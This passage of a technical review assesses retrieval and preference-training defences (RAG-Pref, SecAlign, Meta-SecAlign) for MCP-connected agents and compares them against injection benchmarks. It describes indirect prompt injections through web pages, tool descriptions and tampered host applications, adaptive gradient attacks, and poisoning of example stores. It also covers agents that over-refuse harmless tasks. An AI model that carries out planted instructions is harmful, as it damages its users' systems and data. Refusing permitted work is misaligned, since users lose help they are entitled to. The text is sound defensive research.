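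Halloran's results give some idea of how good a checker would have to be. If a model refuses a share $r_0$ of attacks by itself and a share $r$ with RAG-Pref, a checker achieves the same rate by catching this share of the attacks that the model would otherwise accept:

$$d = \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

| Model | Refusals with no defence | Refusals with RAG-Pref | Share the checker must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
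| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 95% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 64% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 28% | 15% |

RAG-Pref would be hard for a separate checker to match on Llama-3.1-8B, but a mediocre checker could match it on the smallest model. The checker can also be a different model from the agent. For example, a developer could give the examples to Llama-3.1-8B, which used them better than Llama-3.2-1B did, and have it check the smaller model. A comparison with RAG-Pref would be fair only if both systems also had the same false refusal rate on harmless tasks that resemble attacks.

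### What carries over to RAG-Pref

The results for safety checkers give general support to retrieval. Class-RAG improved on unfamiliar data when Chen and colleagues added examples, and corrected cases raised macro-F1 from 0.818 to 0.891 in the LiSA experiments. In both, a model used stored cases to separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones without further training, an ability RAG-Pref also depends on.

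It also depends on whether the answering model acts on what it has recognised, which a checker's accuracy doesn't show. A checker chooses between two labels, while an agent has to refuse a user who wants help, possibly after starting the task. Some of Halloran's models warned about security and still offered to help.

The checkers also provide no evidence that contrastive information helps. Class-RAG retrieves labelled requests, without the bad responses that RAG-Pref adds. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) is closer to RAG-Pref, because it uses retrieved safety examples to protect the model itself. Its preliminary study found that a very small set of examples against a particular jailbreak made models much more robust to that jailbreak. But these are examples of safe behaviour, so the finding supports retrieving refusals and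 doesn't show whether the prompt should also include harmful tool calls.

The LiSA experiments suggest that RAG-Pref's developers could try storing rules alongside examples. Broad rules worked better than raw cases when the reports were reliable, and narrow rules helped most where similar cases needed different decisions, as requests about logs and passwords do. The example store could hold a rule that searching for credentials requires evidence of permission, next to the examples that illustrate it.

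## Attacks that arrive through tool results

RAG-Pref's refusal tests do not cover indirect prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is in a web page, file or tool result. Halloran gave every request directly to the models and scored their written replies, so no model opened a page or ran a tool. The results may not hold for planted instructions, because RAG-Pref retrieves examples based on what the user asks.

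### How a planted instruction reaches the agent

The recipe page in Halloran's demonstrations made an earlier attack easier. The earlier version required the victim to download a compromised file, but with the recipe page the attacker only has to publish a page that the victim's agent saves to a database. The attack needs only three MCP servers, which control a browser, run the database and edit files. Halloran notes that all three ship with the Claude desktop application.

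His two demonstrations differ in how much they prove. In one, the user asked about the chosen topic and the agent changed a file that controls who can log in to the computer. In the other, the user also gave the agent permission in advance to perform any actions the search returned. The search returned nothing relevant, so the agent reread the web page, found an instruction it had already described as suspicious, and carried it out because of that permission. This is still a bad failure, but the user's blanket approval contributed to it.

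Halloran (2026) defends refusal rates as the main measure because a model must be able to decline a malicious request before anyone asks whether the attack would work. That is reasonable when the user is malicious. But when the malicious instruction is planted in a tool result, the agent should accept the user's request and then recognise the malicious instruction during the task, in text it fetched itself.

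### A search that uses only the user's request

Suppose an agent with RAG-Pref gets a request $x$, makes $t$ tool calls and receives the results $o_1, \dots, o_t$. It chooses its next action $a$ from

$$\pi_\theta\big(a \mid x,\, Z^w(x),\, Z^l(x),\, o_1, \dots, o_t\big)$$

The preferred examples $Z^w$ and the dispreferred examples $Z^l$ depend only on $x$, so a planted instruction in $o_t$ cannot change them.

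If two numbers represent each text, a harmless request to search some notes might be at (0.9, 0.3), a stored example of an ordinary search at (0.8, 0.4), and a stored attack on a startup file at (−0.1, 0.9). The request is 0.14 from the ordinary search and 1.17 from the attack, so RAG-Pref retrieves the ordinary example. The agent then reads a planted instruction to alter a startup file, at (−0.2, 0.95). This instruction is only 0.11 from the stored attack, but RAG-Pref never compares them.

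The effect depends on what the stores contain. If both mix harmless tasks with attacks, as Halloran described in 2026, a harmless request may retrieve only harmless tasks. The agent would then encounter the planted instruction with no attacks or refusals among its examples, after being told to stay close to examples of compliance. That could be worse than no retrieval, since plain RAG with harmless examples nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusals in 2025.

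If the dispreferred store contains only attacks, as in the 2025 description, the prompt will always include some, because the search returns the nearest $k$ however far away they are. Those attacks might make the agent more cautious in general. But the search would have picked them because they resemble the user's harmless request, so they might work no better than two fixed examples.

### Searching again after each tool result

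A developer could run the search again whenever a tool returns a result, using that result as the query. The search might then retrieve attacks that resemble the planted instruction. No one seems to have tested RAG-Pref this way. The most similar method is AGrail, which searches its memory using the agent's proposed action, but it is a separate checker with several other parts.

Long tool results are harder to check because the embedding model that Halloran used reads only about the first 256 tokens of a text by default, and the instruction in his demonstrations was at the bottom of a recipe page. The developer would have to split the page and search with each piece. At Halloran's chunk settings, a page of 8,000 characters makes 33 pieces, and retrieving two examples from each store for every piece would add 132 examples to the prompt. Keeping only the closest matches would shorten the prompt,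 but the search would still return examples for a harmless page unless the developer also set a cut-off distance, and a legitimate guide to server administration could easily fall within it.

The stored responses are also unsuitable because Halloran's preferred response to an attack is a refusal. If a planted sentence retrieves that example and the agent copies it, the agent will refuse a user who asked for something harmless. The attacker fails to damage the computer but can make the agent useless on any page he can edit. A better example would show an agent reading a planted instruction, ignoring it and finishing the user's task. Researchers have already built preference pairs of this kind, but they built them for training.

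### Preference training against injected instructions

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to teach models to ignore instructions in the data they process. (Sizhe Chen, the lead author, is not the Chen who worked on Class-RAG.) The training pairs were built from a public collection of instructions, mostly harmless everyday tasks, some with accompanying data. To make a pair, a program adds the instruction from one entry to the data of another. The preferred response answers the original instruction, and the dispreferred response answers the added one.

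In their example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes a test for prime numbers, followed by a question about dinosaurs. The preferred response is the function, and the dispreferred one is a fact about dinosaurs. In a tenth of the pairs, the added text also imitates a completed answer, so the second instruction looks like the start of a new task. Labeling the pairs doesn't require judging whether anything is harmful, because the preferred response depends on where an instruction appears.

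An earlier method, StruQ, trained models only to give the preferred response. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves the response to the injected instruction too likely. In their tests on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of that response fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign. SecAlign did not make the preferred responses less likely, so likelihood displacement, the side effect of DPO that can make good responses rarer, does not seem to have been a problem.

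SecAlign stopped all the hand-written injections in the tests. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that automatically search for wording that works on a particular model. The strongest of these succeeded 97% of the time against Llama3-8B-Instruct with no defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 89%, 27% and 1%. The models' scores for general answer quality did not fall.

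The same paper compares SecAlign with In-Context, a defence that uses demonstrations, and describes the protection from In-Context as very limited. The automated attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the existing defences in that comparison. This is discouraging for RAG-Pref, although the test did not use retrieved examples.

SecAlign's training settings also bear on whether Halloran tested DPO fairly. Chen and colleagues used LoRA and tuned the learning rate for each model to between $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 280 to 400 times Halloran's. Chen and colleagues also multiplied the LoRA update by one eighth, which offsets part of the difference but probably not most of it.

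### What the training cost in usefulness

SecAlign can make a model much worse at agent tasks, a side effect that earlier tests had not shown. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and ran the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with and without injections. The model completed 59.8% of the harmless tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. No injection succeeded against the trained model, but this is weak evidence of security because the model completed so few harmless tasks.

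Chen and colleagues traced much of the damage to the position of the added instructions. SecAlign always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows a system prompt full of other instructions. In one case, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

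The new version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the added instructions at the beginning of the data. It also has the model write its own training responses before training begins, whereas SecAlign took them from a public dataset written by an old OpenAI model. The model answers the clean task to produce the preferred response and the added instruction alone to produce the dispreferred one.

With its own responses but no change of position, the 70B model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. With both changes it completed 84.5%. Chen and colleagues then kept the new positions but replaced the model's own responses with those of other models. It completed 15.5% of the tasks with responses from the old OpenAI model and 57.7% with responses from GPT-5, a much stronger model. GPT-5's responses also made the model less secure on InjecAgent, another test of injections against agents,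 where attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% with the model's own responses.

This strengthens the case against Halloran's preference pairs for attacks, because the model being trained generated neither the tool calls nor the fixed refusal.

The table gives AgentDojo results before and after Meta-SecAlign training for four models.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Injections that succeeded |
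|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | 26.7% → 2.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% → 54.6% | 4.9% → 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% → 84.5% | 14.7% → 1.9% |

The training usually lowers task completion by one or two percentage points. The large gain for Llama-3.3-70B is specific to that model, which before the training often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating calls. Chen and colleagues do not know why the training fixed these problems. On WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks, the same model's completion rate fell slightly, from 62.2% to 59.5%.

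A developer can weaken or strengthen Meta-SecAlign's defence without retraining by changing the scale of the LoRA update.

### Ignoring an instruction and refusing a request

A model should ignore injected instructions, even harmless ones, and still do what the user asked. To do this, it has to distinguish the user's text from outside text, but it doesn't have to judge whether an instruction is harmful. Meta-SecAlign separates outside text from the user's text by putting it in its own marked part of the prompt.

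A falsely benign request can't be recognized by its position, because it comes from the user, whose instructions the model normally follows. The same words could be legitimate from an administrator, so the model has to judge the purpose of the request and whether the user has permission. DPO's better results on injections are therefore unsurprising, since the training can teach a general rule about position and a program can produce as many varied examples as the developer wants.

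Both projects trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Halloran's training raised the model's mean refusal rate on falsely benign requests from 35% to 43%. Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of an automated injection attack on the model from 87.0% to 20.7%. The two measures are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that neither the model nor DPO itself caused the weak result in Halloran's test. Possible causes include the task, the preference pairs and the training settings.

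Halloran's narrower conclusion, that DPO as he trained it gave these models limited ability to refuse falsely benign requests, still stands. He also concludes more broadly that training-based methods struggle against attacks that target MCP. Many of those attacks are injections, but he did not train or test any model on injections. Meta-SecAlign is a counterexample for injections that a person writes in advance, though it was not tested on MCP servers.

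Chen and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so Meta-SecAlign, in turn, does not defend against the 115 requests in Halloran's test. A developer worried about both malicious users and malicious web pages will need a defence for each.

Training on refusals might still give some protection against injections. A model that has learned not to alter startup files may refuse whether the instruction comes from a user or a web page, and its trained weights apply at every step of a task. RAG-Pref's examples help only if the search finds them. DPO could therefore protect better than RAG-Pref against planted instructions, even in models where DPO performed much worse on direct requests.

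A researcher could test this with Halloran's data by placing each of the 115 attacks in a file or page that an agent has to read for a harmless task, then comparing DPO, ordinary RAG-Pref, and a version of RAG-Pref that searches again after each tool result. The researcher should record both whether the agent carried out the attack and whether it finished the task.

### What the MCP benchmarks cover

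Two benchmarks already run attacks through real MCP tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines 65 ordinary tasks with malicious tools and planted data. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attaches one attack to each of 245 tasks in areas such as web search, financial analysis and code repository management. Many of the 245 tasks need several steps.

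| | Halloran's refusal test | MCP Security Bench | MCP-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test cases | 115 | 2,000 | 245 |
| Source of the attack | The user | Tools and retrieved data | Servers (75%), the user (13%), the application (12%) |
| Tools run during the test | None | Real tools | Real tools |
| Evidence of success or failure | Written reply | Changes in the workspace | Automatic checks on the record of the run |
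| Measures completion of a harmless task under attack | No | Yes | Yes |

In many of these attacks, the agent sees nothing it could sensibly refuse. In one of Zong and colleagues' cases, a user asks about holdings in one company, but a tool's description tells the agent to look up a different company. The agent plans correctly but reports the wrong figures. In other cases, the attacker alters the application that connects the user to the model, for instance so that it rewrites the request before the model receives it. These attacks succeeded most often, and neither DPO nor retrieved examples can do much if the model never receives what the user wrote.

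About 32 of Zong and colleagues' cases come from the user's side, including attempts to steal credentials and gain remote access. These are the closest to Halloran's requests. Almost half of all the cases aim only to make the task fail, so an agent that refuses the whole task in response to those attacks achieves the attacker's goal. Zong and colleagues found that models that performed better on tasks tended to have weaker defences, and no model was strong at both.

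Zhang and colleagues report success rates for twelve kinds of attack on ten models. The table covers five of those models and gives the rates for three kinds of attack and the average over all twelve.

| Model | Instruction in retrieved data | Instruction in a tool's description | Tool result posing as the user | Average of all 12 | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
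| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 4.9% | 35.1% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 63.9% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 18.4% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 86.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 52.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 48.9% | 0.3% | 37.2% | 84.3% |

The first column is closest to Halloran's recipe page. Llama-3.1-8B, on which RAG-Pref worked best, never followed an instruction in retrieved data, so RAG-Pref would have had nothing to improve. But the model completed only a third of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak an agent to carry out the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were generally easier to attack, because the attacks require good tool use. The rates in this column are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

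The second column shows a gap in Meta-SecAlign's protection. MCP applications usually put tool descriptions in the system prompt, which Meta-SecAlign trains models to trust, so an instruction in a malicious tool's description would count as trusted text. GPT-5's results fit this concern, since it followed instructions in tool descriptions about half the time but almost never followed a tool result posing as the user. But the Llama models show the opposite pattern.

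To combine safety and usefulness, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed under attack (PUA) by the share of attacks that fail:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, and NRP is net resilient performance. GPT-5 scores $0.843 \times 0.628$, or 53%, the best of the ten, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 27%. NRP is fairer than a refusal rate because an agent that declines everything scores zero. But multiplying two averages doesn't show how often an agent completes its task and resists the attack in the same run. If an agent completes half its tasks and half the attacks succeed, its score is 25%, while the true share of runs that are both useful and safe could be anywhere from zero to 50%. MCP-SafetyBench records both outcomes for each run, so a researcher can count those runs directly.

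Zhang and colleagues also tried a trained classifier that blocks risky tool interactions. It reduced average attack success from 40.4% to 28.7%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. The combined score of GPT-5, the best agent, fell from 53.0% to 46.7%.

A third benchmark, *MCPSecBench* (2025), tests 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor. Its attacks succeeded against every part of the system it examined, including the protocol and the host application. Judging by their published descriptions, none of the three benchmarks tests RAG-Pref as a defence.

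### Newer closed models

RAG-Pref's refusal results come from small open models, and commercial models now resist many standard injections without RAG-Pref. Chen and colleagues gave several commercial models the same tests as Meta-SecAlign, putting the injected text in the result of a tool call.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 79.4% | 80.4% | 63.9% | 92.8% |
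| AgentDojo: injections that succeeded | 20.4% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 2.3% |
| WASP: injections that fully succeeded | 2.4% | 0% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| SEP: injections that succeeded | 37.4% | 52.6% | 76.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro perform well on the tasks in the two agent benchmarks, and few injections succeed against them. RAG-Pref can therefore barely improve their resistance to those attacks. But both models did badly on SEP, which has no agent task and hides extra instructions in text the model has to process. Their safety on the agent benchmarks may depend on recognising what a typical attack looks like.

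GPT-5's results also vary widely between benchmarks. Injections succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo, but 30% of the time when Zhang and colleagues planted them in retrieved data. The tasks and the wording differ, and the second figure comes from few cases. Even so, a low rate on one benchmark doesn't establish that a model resists injections in general.

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures do not describe the most capable current models. The figures also cover only injections, so they do not show how often GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would refuse the kind of request Halloran tested, a friendly one from a malicious user.

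### Attackers who know the defence

All of RAG-Pref's refusal rates come from fixed requests that GPT-4o wrote without trying to defeat the method. Results against fixed attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability to adaptive ones. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general tasks, hand-written injections succeeded against the 70B Meta-SecAlign model 0.5% of the time, while an adaptive attack that used the model's gradients to find effective wording succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other adaptive methods also defeat their model and that prompt injection remains unsolved.

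Halloran leaves adaptive attacks to future work, particularly requests written by attackers who know the stored examples. He has published his attack dataset but withheld the models he trained on it, reasoning that a model trained on detailed attack patterns is easier to misuse. But RAG-Pref uses the dataset itself as the defence, so anyone with the stored examples and the same public embedding model can work out which examples a request will retrieve before sending it. Keeping the examples private would make this harder, though an attacker could still learn from repeated attempts.

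Using tool results to search for examples would create another vulnerability. Whoever wrote a web page the agent read would also be writing the search query, and could try to influence which examples the agent receives. A convincing test would give attackers the stored examples and a fixed number of attempts, then report how many attacks eventually succeeded.

Attackers might also tamper with the store, which neither of Halloran's papers tests. With $k$ at 2, a single malicious entry in the preferred store could make up half of the examples the model is told to follow. RAG-Pref puts those examples in the system prompt, where injection training would not teach the model to distrust them.

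The risk depends on who can write to the store. If a developer adds examples automatically from user reports or past sessions, outsiders can influence what the store contains. An agent that handles files could overwrite its own examples if the store is in a folder it can edit. Keeping the store where the agent can't edit it and reviewing every new entry would prevent the simplest tampering, but the review would delay the quick updates that make retrieval attractive.
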